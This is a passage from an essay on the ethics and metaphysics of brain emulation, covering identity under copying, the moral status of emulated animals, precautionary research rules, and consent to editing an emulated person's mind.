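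Before the copying, the original John's thoughts would cause the later thoughts of both John A and John B, so it made sense for him to care equally about them. After the copying, each John has this causal link only to his own future. John A's present thoughts, for example, will cause the thoughts he has in ten minutes but not John B's. The change in attitude is therefore what we would expect from Parfit's relation R.

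Olson describes a case that is harder for Hayworth to answer. Two societies have the same scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to question a replica, because it thinks the real Wittgenstein has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself, to attract visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan. If running it brings Wittgenstein back, then reviving him is no different from making a replica, yet originals and replicas are surely different. Olson regards this and the branching problem as symptoms of a deeper problem, since both also arise for teleportation.

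A defender of uploading could deny that the British society has any way to spare Wittgenstein. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* distinguishes types from tokens, which allows a person to branch. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token. On this approach, the two societies could each have Wittgenstein, just as two libraries can have the same novel. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is this kind of abstract object, which the leading theories of identity deny.

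The comparison with novels removes the contradiction but creates a serious problem. If the Austrians upset their Wittgenstein, only that token suffers. What people fear about death or torture happens to tokens, so the survival of the type may be little comfort.

### Knight's argument from relativity

Knight (2025), in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, argues that three assumptions can't all be true:

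1. Supervenience: some physical state is enough by itself to produce a person's conscious state.
2. Identity: that conscious state belongs to a particular person, and the conscious states that develop from it belong to the same person.
3. Copiability: somebody can create the same physical state elsewhere without stopping other instances of it from developing.

Suppose a scientist records Alice's state, destroys the original and creates two copies far apart. By the first two assumptions, each copy is Alice. They open their eyes facing opposite ways, so their experiences diverge. Knight asks which of the two Alice experiences, and rejects every answer:

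- She can't experience neither, because either copy alone would have been enough to produce her, and the other is too far away to interfere.
- She can't experience only one, because nature has no way to choose. A rule that the first copy becomes Alice would fail, because in relativity there may be no fact about which was first. If the computers are 10,000 kilometres apart and start less than about 33 milliseconds apart, light can't get from one start to the other, and observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order.
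- She can't experience both, because what each copy experiences depends only on what happens where it is.

Knight gives a similar argument for copies made at different times. Alice's experience today would have to depend on whether somebody copies her again tomorrow, so a later event would affect an earlier one.

A defender of branching would reject the second assumption as Knight uses it, because each copy can be a continuation of Alice without being the same person as the other copy. Each copy sees only her own surroundings, so nobody has both views at once and no signal has to pass between them. Knight's objection to "both" applies only if a single subject experiences the two scenes together.

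Knight concedes that the contradiction disappears if identity can split. He says that in that case nothing physical can be copied to produce a conscious state of the original person. Defenders of branching deny this, since on their view the copied state produces a continuation of Alice each time. Knight also dismisses philosophers' cases of splitting as circular because they assume that copying is possible. But his own argument assumes the same thing to derive a contradiction, so he needs to show that splitting would be impossible even if copying were possible.

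He defends the second assumption mainly by arguing that science depends on it, since a scientist must expect to be the same person when she sets up an experiment and when she reads the result. Branching is consistent with this, because if somebody copied her halfway through, both continuations would remember setting up the experiment and each could read the result.

Knight (2020), in *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, claimed to refute copying outright. The 2025 paper claims only that copying and lasting identity are incompatible, though Knight still thinks copying is the one to give up. His argument succeeds against theories that break a tie between copies in favor of the one that started first.

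### One experience or two

If the machines in Iceland and Singapore run identical minds in step, there may be two streams of experience or one stream with two physical bases. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls these views Duplication and Unification. He sets personal identity aside, because one person might have two streams, or two people might share one.

Bostrom argues for Duplication partly from ethics. Suppose an engineer runs a thousand copies, in step, of an emulation that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, this causes no more pain than running one. Torturing somebody would also be less bad if an exact copy of their resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere, so nobody could cause any pain or pleasure that would not have existed anyway.

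His other main argument is that if Unification were true, we could learn very little from measurements. In a large enough universe, some astronomers will get wrong readings by chance. If the radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, far more astronomers will measure 2.7 than 3.1, which is why a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. But under Unification, each exact experience counts only once, however many astronomers have it, so correct readings would be no more common than wrong ones.

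Zuboff defends Unification by imagining two identical brains on an operating table. Surgeons swap matching parts until each brain is made entirely of parts from the other. You never seem to jump across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about identity, and that there could be two streams of experience throughout, whichever side each person ends up on.

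Bostrom's case for Duplication is persuasive, though it relies heavily on how unpleasant the alternative would be. A supporter of Unification could say that torture wrongs a victim even when it adds no new experience to the universe. The arguments from infinity also depend on the universe containing exact duplicates of us. The example of the thousand emulations doesn't depend on that assumption, and it is the one engineers might actually face.

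The number of streams of experience may depend on how the computer is wired. If engineers split every wire and component of a computer lengthwise, insulated the halves from each other and moved them apart, Bostrom thinks one stream would become two when the insulation went in, because each half could then respond independently to different inputs. The distance between the halves makes no difference. If engineers instead duplicate every logic gate but combine the outputs before the next gate, there is still only one stream, because a single gate is far too simple to have an experience. Running an emulation on a complete second computer would therefore double the emulated person's headache, but adding backup circuits of this kind would not.

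Partial insulation, or unreliable components that happen to give the right outputs, might produce a fraction of a stream of experience, such as Bostrom's example of 0.85 of a mind. The person would not notice, because 0.85 of a pain feels the same as a whole one. There is less of it only in the sense that one person's pain is less than two people's. This suggests a reply to Chalmers's fading-qualia argument. As chips replaced a person's neurons, the amount of experience might shrink while its quality stayed the same, so the person would have no change to notice.

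### Deleting a copy

Suppose the operators of the two machines want to delete the copy in Iceland while the copies are still identical. The effect depends on the answer to Bostrom's question. Under Unification, deleting one copy changes nothing, because the same experience continues in Singapore. Under Duplication, one of two streams of experience ends, which is a loss if the copies are enjoying themselves and a relief if they are in pain. Either way, every memory and plan survives in the other copy.

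Whether anybody dies depends on the theory of identity:

- On a biological theory, Dave died with his brain, so deleting the copy can't kill him, though it might kill somebody new.
- With a non-branching clause, neither copy is Dave. If each is a new person, deletion kills one of them even though the survivor is exactly like them.
- A simple closest-continuer theory has a stranger result. The copies tie, so neither is Dave, but deleting one breaks the tie and could make the other Dave. Each copy would then have a reason to want the other gone.
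- On Parfit's view and the branching view, Dave as he was before the scan still has a continuation. It is less clear what the Iceland copy loses, because the next thought in Singapore is the one it would have had, but its own state doesn't cause that thought.

Engineers could remove this last doubt by pausing both machines, checking that the files match bit for bit, and restarting one machine from a file that takes half its data from each copy. The survivor would then depend causally on both copies.

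In practice, copies would stay identical only if engineers kept them so, because different random events soon make the simulated neurons spike differently in each run. But these differences don't always lead to noticeably different experiences. The copies might have much the same thoughts until one heard something the other didn't.

Once the two copies' experiences differ, Unification no longer gives a reason to think that deleting the Iceland copy is harmless, because its stream of experience has no exact duplicate in Singapore. Deleting it after an hour apart also destroys an hour of memories. For Dave before the scan, this is like losing an hour of memory to a concussion, since he still has a continuation who remembers everything else. The Iceland copy has more to fear, because nobody will continue the thoughts it has had in that hour.

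On the branching view, the copies are now two people, so deleting one ends a person's life, even if they have been separate for only an hour. If what matters in survival comes in degrees, as Parfit's view allows, the loss is small at first and grows as their lives diverge. After ten years in different cities, the survivor might be no more a continuation of the deleted copy than one sibling is of another. Dave expected before the scan that he would not mind losing a copy, but that expectation is therefore a poor guide to what the copy loses later.

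Deleting a file that has never run ends no stream of experience. But if the file is the only record of Dave, deleting it removes his last chance of surviving, on any theory that lets him survive as a copy. Operators who need to free a computer can save a running copy's state before they stop it, so that someone could restart it later with its memory of the hour in Iceland intact.

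## What is owed to an emulation that may or may not be conscious

Researchers will probably alter and delete many emulated animals long before anyone can delete a copy of a person. Scientists are likely to attempt whole animal brains before a human one, according to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. The early models will be incomplete and partly wrong, and researchers will have to change them to improve them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a loop in which modellers compare an emulation's activity and behaviour with the animal's, then use the differences to work out what the model lacks. Their report leaves out ethics and consciousness, but a model might begin to feel something during this loop, and nobody would know when.

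### Grounds for moral status

A being has moral status if it or its interests matter morally for its own sake, in the definition used by Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. An ordinary laptop has none, since smashing it wrongs only the owner. Philosophers have proposed several grounds for moral status:

- Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, uses the word in this sense and stresses that it requires no ability to reason or reflect.
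- Agency is the capacity to have goals and act on them. On some views, frustrating an agent's goals can harm it even if it feels nothing.
- Personhood requires more, usually including an awareness of oneself over time and the ability to reason about how to live.

An accurate emulation of a mouse would have some agency and might be sentient, but it would not be a person. An emulation might also have agency without sentience. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum finds it reasonable to define beliefs and desires by what they do, but much less reasonable to define an experience of green that way. If he is right, an emulated mouse could want to leave a maze without feeling anything.

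*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 experts, most of whom doubted that a computer could be well or badly off without experiences. Caviola and Saad add that the respondents may have underrated this possibility, because their answers reflected little of the published arguments for it.

### Whether the material matters

Bostrom and Shulman propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. They propose a companion principle for beings that differ only in how they came into existence, so a scanned mouse would not have a lower status than a mouse born in a cage.

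The first principle applies only to beings with the same experience, so it can't settle whether an emulated mouse has any experience. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the brain's own biology could accept the principle and still deny the emulation any moral status based on sentience. Bostrom and Shulman reject that theory and hold that a sufficiently accurate human emulation would be conscious, though they offer all their propositions very tentatively.

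They also mention two possible exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's status, as they do for pets and babies. On this view, an emulated mouse kept as a pet might have a higher status, and so more protection, than an identical one in a laboratory.

The other exception comes from Shelly Kagan, who thinks a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities. He reasons that the process that created the human could easily have created somebody with typical abilities. By the same reasoning, a failed emulation of a person would have a higher status than an emulated animal with equal abilities if the scan could easily have succeeded.

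Equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. Doctors may give a scarce treatment to the younger of two patients because that patient has more to gain. Similarly, a lethal dose might harm an emulated mouse less than a living one if the laboratory can restore the emulation from a file.

### How likely an emulation is to be conscious

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked experts how likely it was that some brain simulations could in principle have subjective experiences. The median answer was 88 percent, compared with 70 percent for machine learning systems such as language models. But when the experts divided probability among the kinds of computer system that might be conscious first, the median for a brain simulation was only 15 percent, compared with 50 percent for machine learning and 20 percent for no conscious computer system ever existing.

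The 88 percent figure covers any brain simulation that anyone could ever build, so it is not the chance that the next mouse model will feel pain. That model may lack neuromodulators and have thousands of wrong parameters. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who take the subject seriously. In a 2020 survey they cite, only 36 percent of philosophers of mind chose functionalism about consciousness, the view most favourable to conscious emulations, though it was the most popular answer.

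### Which emulated animals might be sentient

Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to design precautions. This approach doesn't require anyone to agree on a probability. Mice, adult fish and adult insects are candidates. Nematode worms are only "investigation priorities", meaning that further research might make them candidates.

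Birch would treat a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse as a candidate for sentience if it behaved in the ways that made the animal one. He accepts that sentience might depend on processes too small to affect behaviour, but thinks we shouldn't gamble on that. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he calls emulating an animal's nervous system the most obvious route to sentient AI.

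No existing model clearly meets this standard. In an insect-like program, Birch would look for signs such as tending wounds, avoiding places where it was hurt, and weighing one motive against another. Eon's virtual fly can't learn to avoid anything, and trained controllers move its legs. Even a perfect emulation of a worm would only be an investigation priority. Emulation researchers study larval zebrafish, and Birch says larval vertebrates need more investigation.

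Partial emulations need a different standard, because part of a brain may not behave like any animal. Birch has a rule for neural organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. An organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces a cycle of sleep and waking. If the same rule applied to software, the ten-million-neuron simulation of mouse cortex would not be a candidate, since it has no brainstem. Connecting a brainstem to the simulation would be an obvious point to stop and ask for an ethical review.

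How modellers build an emulation affects how well its behaviour serves as evidence of sentience. A language model can describe pain convincingly because it learned from people's descriptions, so Birch discounts what it says as evidence. If an emulation built from anatomy nursed an injured paw, though nobody had trained it to, this would be much better evidence. The same behaviour would prove little if the modellers had fitted the emulation to films of injured mice.

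### Sandberg's rule

The best-known precautionary rule for emulations is Sandberg's principle of assuming the most. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real ones. As BioEdge reports it, the rule is that researchers should suppose an emulation may have every mental property of its original, and treat it accordingly. If it would be cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, researchers should not pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse either.

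Unlike Birch's standard, this rule doesn't depend on behaviour, so it protects a mouse emulation that has no body and can't flinch. But the original mouse may be a poor guide to what a faulty copy needs. If a wrong parameter kept the neurons that signal pain active all the time, the emulation could be in constant agony even while its keepers gave it all the care a healthy mouse needs.

The rule also protects emulations only as well as people protect the originals. Birch raises this problem for the philosopher Susan Schneider's proposal to extend the legal protections of sentient beings to AI systems that may be conscious. In a country whose laws don't protect laboratory rats, an emulated rat would gain nothing from equal treatment. Birch therefore wants laws strong enough to prevent needless suffering in both animals and emulations.

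According to Live Science, Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the model. A programmer could simulate a painkiller by blocking the ion channels of the neurons that detect injury, so that these neurons never fire. A living animal can't be anaesthetised so completely without side effects. However, pain can also arise within the brain, as when amputees feel pain in a missing limb, and animals can suffer from fear or hunger. Leaving out more of the systems that produce suffering would reduce the risk but make the model less like a real animal. This would ruin a study of painkillers, though it would hardly matter in a study of vision.

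### What a laboratory does to an emulation

The ordinary work of building and testing an emulation could cause several kinds of harm.

An automatic search for parameters that fit the recordings may try thousands of settings, most of them wrong. If inhibition is too weak, for instance, activity can spread through the network as it does in an epileptic seizure. The search might run overnight and record only a score for each setting, so nobody would see what happened in the bad runs. Modellers could reduce the risk by tuning small circuits separately before connecting them, and by having the program stop a run when it detects seizure-like activity.

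**Lesioning and stimulation.** Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to test emulations by their responses to controlled disturbances as well as by their normal activity. This gives a careful laboratory scientific reasons to silence some neurons and stimulate others, including some that signal pain or fear. The laboratory can reverse damage by loading an undamaged file, but this doesn't undo any distress during the run. A lesion could also hide distress, since an emulated mouse without motor neurons could not struggle or squeal, whatever it felt.

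While an emulation is paused, none of its simulated neurons change state, so on most views it experiences nothing. If it later resumes from the same state, it will not notice the gap. Pausing it during a painful procedure therefore spares it no pain unless somebody changes its state before resuming. Pausing only part of the brain is riskier, because the rest would keep running without its usual inputs. A paused emulation of a person could also lose years with friends and relatives who went on ageing.

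Restoring an emulation to its state before a painful test removes the memory of the test and any lasting fear, but the pain still happened. If researchers restore the same emulated mouse a hundred times and shock it each time, it might feel every shock as its first. If they saved the state while the mouse was frightened, it will start every run frightened.

Permanently shutting down an emulation takes away whatever good experiences it would have had. Sandberg considers what it means to "kill" one version of an emulation while others keep running, according to *Can software suffer?* (2014), Cision's press release about his paper. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early AI systems so that people can compensate them later, and a laboratory could do the same with its emulations.

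Saving every mouse would be expensive. If each file takes up 1 to 2 terabytes, the final states of 10,000 runs would fill 10 to 20 petabytes. A laboratory could instead keep one starting state, along with the inputs and random numbers of each run, and use them to recreate any final state exactly. But that would mean running the experiment again, including any pain it involved.

### Faulty emulations of people

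The same operations are more serious when the emulation is of a person. BioEdge reports that Sandberg regards flawed human emulations as something like patients, whom researchers may not be free to switch off.

An emulation that may be conscious might be mistreated in the way one hospital patient was. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who developed a brain inflammation at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. Her carers assumed she was unconscious and never explained her feeding tube. When she could communicate again, she said she had been terrified and had held her breath to try to escape the pain of having her airway cleared. An emulated person with a working brain model but faulty connections to a virtual body might also look unconscious.

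Birch recommends that doctors treat apparent signs of pain in unresponsive patients as they would in anyone else, and give pain relief. He also thinks that decisions about ending life support should usually wait until the patient's condition has stabilized. Unlike a patient, a faulty emulation can be paused, so it won't be in pain or get worse while engineers look for the error. What the original person agreed to before the scan also matters, but their consent is not evidence that the emulation isn't suffering.

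### A worked decision

Suppose a laboratory wants to test treatments for nerve damage. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The laboratory could either use 400 living mice, each of which would be in pain for an hour despite painkillers, or do 10,000 test runs on an emulated mouse, each covering an hour of simulated time. The laboratory puts the chance that the emulation suffers at 5 percent and assumes that an hour of its pain, if it has any, is as bad as an hour of a living mouse's.

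If the emulation suffers, the runs cause 10,000 hours of pain. At a 5 percent probability of suffering, the expected total is 500 hours, compared with 400 for the live experiment, so on these numbers the live experiment is better. The two are equal at 4 percent, so a small change in this probability, which nobody can measure, would reverse the decision.

The result depends even more on how the laboratory counts the runs:

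| How the runs count | Hours of pain if the emulation suffers | Expected hours at 1% | At 5% | At 20% | Equal to live experiment at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run counts for an hour | 10,000 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Exact repeats count once, and 2,000 runs are different | 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Every run counts, but the pain lasts six minutes | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 40% |

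The second row assumes that identical runs share one experience. Bostrom and Shulman instead hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one. In practice few runs would be identical, because researchers would normally change the dose or the random numbers. Bostrom and Shulman also think that computing speed does not affect the amount of experience. If so, an hour of simulated pain counts as an hour even if the computer runs it in a minute.

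The runs all use the same model, so either all the emulated mice suffer or none do. The expected figure of 500 hours therefore combines a 95 percent chance of no pain with a 5 percent chance of 10,000 hours, which is 25 times as much as in the live experiment. Someone who cares especially about avoiding the worst outcome might prefer to use living mice even if the chance of that outcome were only 2 percent.

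Virtual painkillers could change the answer more than any refinement of these estimates. The 5 percent chance of suffering might be the product of a 10 percent chance that the emulation has experiences and a 50 percent chance that, if it has them, the procedure hurts it. If blocking the pain neurons reduced the chance of hurting a conscious emulation to 5 percent, the overall chance of suffering would fall to 0.5 percent and the expected pain to 50 hours.

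The comparison should also include the animals used to build the emulation. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has pointed out that developing accurate virtual animals will probably require experiments on real ones. If that took 200 mice, each in pain for an hour, and the emulation were used only for this study, it would be the better choice only if its chance of suffering were below 2 percent. If the emulation were used for 50 studies, building it would add only four hours of mouse pain to each.

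Finally, the emulation might not replace live experiments one for one. Harvard Political Review reports the hope that scientists could study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. This is good for the science, but if runs are so easy to repeat that the laboratory does 100,000 of them, the probability of consciousness at which the two options are equal falls to 0.4 percent.

A favourable result wouldn't entitle the laboratory to cause pain it could easily avoid. In Birch's framework, suffering is gratuitous if the activity is indefensible or if the people responsible fail to take proportionate precautions. Bostrom and Shulman say there may be fewer excuses for harming digital minds than for harming animals, because it may be easier to design digital minds that do the same job without suffering.

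### The cost of precaution

Critics can reasonably object that precaution would block highly valuable research. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that an accurate brain model would show how circuits produce memory and decisions, and let clinicians test psychiatric and neurological treatments faster than in living subjects. If a small chance of suffering, multiplied by thousands of runs, is enough to stop this work, patients will wait longer for treatments and laboratories will keep using living animals.

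This objection is strong against a ban. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so. He fears a "suffering explosion", in which people create vast numbers of suffering artificial beings, perhaps without realizing it. Birch thinks the proposal deserves discussion but notes that a precaution is disproportionate if a less harmful one would reduce the risk enough.

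Birch prefers a licensing scheme. A laboratory that wanted to build a sentience candidate would have to justify the project to an independent panel, follow a code of practice, and disclose the number and kind of candidates it was creating. It would also have to immediately make public any behaviour that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal. Britain already requires independent review of experiments on sentient animals, and the reviewers can keep commercial secrets confidential.

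Under such a system, a panel could approve a whole programme of tuning, along with rules for stopping bad runs, so nobody would need permission for each of 10,000 tests. The paperwork would add work, but little compared with scanning and modelling a mouse brain.

The scope of the rules is also easier to define for emulation than for AI in general. Birch admits that nobody knows which AI systems are likely to be sentient, so a rule for all of them would cover either too much or too little. A laboratory emulating a mouse's brain knows which animal it is copying, so the regulator could begin with the limits that already apply to experiments on that animal, then add rules for restoring and copying emulations, which no animal law covers.

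No reliable test can show whether an emulation suffers, so the panel would have to use judgement. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey disagreed about whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good, though they leaned slightly in favour. Some thought it would give people time to prepare, while others feared it would delay safeguards and lead people to create digital minds later, when more was at stake.

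Metzinger's proposal has one clear advantage over licensing. It would prevent an industry from growing before there are rules for it. Birch compares the situation to the 1950s, when governments could still have stopped the intensive farming of fast-growing chickens fairly easily, and so argues that regulation should run ahead of the technology. Regulators may have very little time to catch up with emulations, because once one working mouse emulation exists as a file, anyone with enough hardware could run a thousand copies.

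## Consent to alteration, and when alteration ends a person

An emulated person, unlike an emulated mouse, can agree to an experiment. Suppose Dave's emulation is conscious and as capable of making decisions as Dave was. If he asks an engineer to remove his fear of spiders, his request seems to make the edit acceptable, as it would if he had asked a therapist. His consent counts for less if the edit changes what he cares about, because the Dave who agrees and the Dave who lives with the result may then want different things.

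### Kinds of alteration

An alteration is a deliberate change to an emulated person's stored state or to the rules for running it. Nobody can yet alter a person this way. Alterations would differ in what they change, how easily an engineer could undo them, and whether the person would notice.

| What changes | Example | How to undo it | Whether the person would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Raising the level of a simulated neuromodulator | Reset the level | Usually, though the new mood affects how they judge it |
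| Ability | Improving short-term memory | Remove the improvement | Usually |
| Memory | Deleting a car crash | Restore the old synapses, if later learning hasn't changed them | Often not, unless somebody mentions the crash |
| Values | Making loyalty matter more than honesty | As for memory, if the person still wants to | Perhaps not, since the new values feel like their own |
| Attachment | Ending love for a former partner | As for values | Probably, since they remember having been in love |

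Operators can reverse any edit by restoring Dave from the file saved on Monday, but this also erases everything he has learned since. Undoing only the edit is harder. If one synapse helps store many memories, putting back its old strength could damage the newer ones.

Some edits are technically easy to reverse but permanent in practice. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may misjudge a change to their motives and then refuse to undo it, because the new motives lead them to keep it. If Dave asks to become more ambitious, the ambitious Dave may regard his old contentment as laziness.

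It also matters who suggested the edit, because a person who requests a change has their own reason for it, while one who accepts an offer may be responding to how it was presented.

### The case for allowing alteration

Treatment is the easiest kind of alteration to defend. If a scanning error gives Dave a constant headache and engineers find the faulty parameter, leaving the error in place just because fixing it would alter his mind would be cruel. Doctors already change minds with drugs, which act on every cell that has the right receptor and take hours to wear off. An engineer could adjust one population of simulated neurons and undo the change at once if Dave disliked the effect.

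Healthy people may also have good reasons to be altered. Bostrom and Shulman mention breaking unwanted habits, keeping promises, enjoying life more and coping better with adversity. Even a change of values can express values the person already has. If Dave is ashamed of his violent temper, he isn't betraying himself by asking to lose it, and making him spend ten years in therapy for the same result would have little point.

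People's minds would still change if edits were forbidden. Dave's synapses change whenever he learns something. Grief, advertising or a new friend can shift his values without his agreement, whereas he at least has the chance to refuse a deliberate edit.

### The case against

Editing a person's mood can separate their feelings from what is happening around them. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* discusses a fictional patient called Cora, whose brain implant treats her depression automatically. If she goes to a funeral, her sadness is appropriate, but the implant cannot distinguish it from illness. An emulated person whose simulated neuromodulators stayed at levels that produce cheerfulness would have the same problem whenever someone close to them died.

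Consent can also be less free than it looks. Dave might agree to delete his grief because his friends are tired of it. Bostrom and Shulman expect pressure from families, employers, religious authorities and political movements, and fear that people will adopt extreme loyalties to please their own side.

Other people may also lose something. If Dave deletes his love for his daughter, she loses a father who loves her, and his consent doesn't cover her loss.

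These objections are strong against edits that change values or attachments but weak against edits that remove headaches, so they support different rules for different edits rather than a general ban. Memory edits are harder to classify, because deleting a memory can be a treatment or a way to escape responsibility.

### Editing memories

In *Should We Be Erasing Memories?*, Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu report that scientists at the Medical College of Georgia claimed they could wipe out traumatic memories in mice. Mice that produced too much of a protein involved in forming memories lost their memories of painful events. Liao and colleagues suggest that such a treatment in people might either erase a memory or reduce its emotional force.

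Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, discuss whether people should be free to use such methods. They raise concerns about truthfulness, appropriate moral reactions, self-knowledge, agency and moral obligations. They conclude that the choice belongs to the individual, provided that it doesn't harm other people or the individual in certain ways, and that there is no prima facie duty to keep the memory. (A prima facie duty is one that holds unless something more important outweighs it.)

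Suppose Dave, tired after a night shift, drove into a cyclist and killed her. If he deletes the memory, he will have false beliefs about his past and feel no remorse. He won't know that he is dangerous when tired, and he won't be able to testify or apologize to her family. If he had only watched the accident from a window and had already given his evidence, most of these problems would disappear, and relieving his nightmares would be a good reason to delete the memory.

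Reducing the memory's emotional force would leave the facts intact, so it avoids most of the objections even in the driver's case. It could still remove remorse he ought to feel. A reasonable compromise would be to weaken the memory just enough to let him sleep while he still cares about what happened.

Deleting the memory of one event from an emulated brain would rarely be enough. If Dave, an emulated person, had his memory of a crash deleted, he would still remember telling his brother about it. The engineers would have to find and delete those later memories too, and there would be more of them the longer he waited before the edit. He would also have to forget asking for the edit, because otherwise he could look up what he had deleted. But then he couldn't confirm afterwards that he had consented, so somebody else would have to keep the record of his consent and decide whether he may ever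 see it.

### Personality change after deep brain stimulation

The closest human evidence comes from deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses deep into the brain. Doctors use it mainly to treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, but some patients and relatives report that it also changes the patient's character. One patient said "I feel like an electric doll", a remark ethicists have often quoted.

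*Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, by Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, reviewed more than 1,535 articles and argued that ethicists had accepted the idea that deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality without enough evidence. A reply by Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, reported that only 12.5 percent of the first-hand studies gave significant support for a link. The eight studies that had investigated such changes all lacked a control group.

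*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) provides newer and better evidence. The study followed 49 patients with Parkinson's disease. Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. The patient and a care partner, usually a spouse, then rated how strongly the patient showed each one, and again six and twelve months after surgery.

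On average, the ratings rose. At six months, 23 patients had gained at least one standard deviation (a measure of how much the ratings vary) on one or more of their characteristics, and four had lost that much. The care partners' ratings showed 21 gains and four losses. These results are reassuring, but all the patients came from one hospital and there was no comparison group without surgery. The main measure also covered only what patients had feared losing, so it might miss a patient who kept his sense of humour but began to gamble.

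Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, reported less favourable results among 17 patients with stimulators. Twelve patients said they had become less outgoing, and 14 of the 17 relatives thought the patient had become more emotionally unstable. But the participants had to recall how the patient used to be, typically about four years after treatment began, and the disease had progressed in the meantime. The study is therefore weaker evidence than Merner's about the effects of stimulation.

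It is more useful as evidence that patients and relatives can disagree. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, whereas seven relatives (four, according to the paper's abstract) thought the patient had become less so. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* reports a similar disagreement. Its 40 patients scored lower on persistence after three months of stimulation. Relatives noticed that the patients thought ahead less, but according to *Becoming more oneself?*, the patients rated themselves as unchanged in this respect. Other people might also notice an alteration to an emulated person before that person does.

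The remaining dispute is partly about whether stimulation changes personality directly or through relief from symptoms, which might upset a marriage or a daily routine. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, point to a lack of randomized trials. Pugh and colleagues doubt that trials could always identify the cause. If a patient's tremor disappears and his personality changes whenever the stimulator is on, and both effects reverse when it is off, either explanation fits. A proper comparison would need patients who got equally good relief by other means, but patients usually receive a stimulator because nothing else has worked.

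Engineers could make this comparison with an emulation. They could correct the tremor with simulated stimulation in one copy and by editing only the movement circuits in another, then compare both with an unaltered copy. Because copies diverge by chance, they would need many runs, and every run would involve a person.

Pugh and colleagues think the cause of a change matters less than whether the change is bad for the patient. They are right about consent, at least. Someone who agrees to deep brain stimulation for a tremor needs to know that his character may change, whatever the mechanism. Patients may not know this. In an Australian study of 11 patients and their caregivers, summarized in *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, few seemed aware of the risk before surgery. For some patients, though, the stimulator restored the personality they had before the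 illness.

### Asking the same person in two states

Informed consent can depend on when a doctor asks for it. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator made him manic. He behaved chaotically, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. Adjusting the stimulation restored his judgement but left him bedridden, and no setting gave him both competence and mobility. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off and he was competent. He chose stimulation, and they committed him to a psychiatric ward, as he wished.

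The patient therefore made the decision while clear-headed and had to live with it while manic. This was probably the best procedure available, because he couldn't understand the choice when manic. But patients don't always judge better without stimulation. A severely depressed patient may refuse treatment because he feels that nothing can help, and might decide more sensibly once the treatment has worked.

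Pugh and colleagues note that drugs wear off, so patients regularly experience life without them, whereas a deep brain stimulator usually runs all the time. Patients are therefore under its influence when they decide whether to keep using it. Stimulation can also cause hypomania, a mild form of mania, which *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation* lists as a possible threat to patients' autonomy.

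With an emulation, engineers could ask both the altered and unaltered Dave within a minute whether they agree to the edit. If both agree, there is little to worry about. If they disagree and only one of them can reason properly, his answer should count for more. But if the edit changes Dave's values, both versions may reason equally well from different values, so engineers can't use a test of competence to decide between them.

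### Consent before the scan

Suppose Dave signs a form before his scan, asking engineers to make the emulation calmer than he is. One could argue that his consent is enough, as it is in surgery. A patient under anaesthetic can't approve each step, so surgeons rely on what he agreed to earlier. The emulation will remember signing and will probably share Dave's reasons for wanting to be calm.

The argument against is that the person who consents may not be the person who bears the result. On a biological theory of identity, Dave is consenting for somebody else. If he survives the scan, he can carry on with his life while a different being lives with the consequences. He also has no experience of life as an emulation, and may not understand what he is agreeing to. In trials of brain stimulation for depression, some patients have mistaken research for treatment designed to benefit them, an error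 called "therapeutic misconception". The first people to volunteer for scanning could easily make the same mistake.

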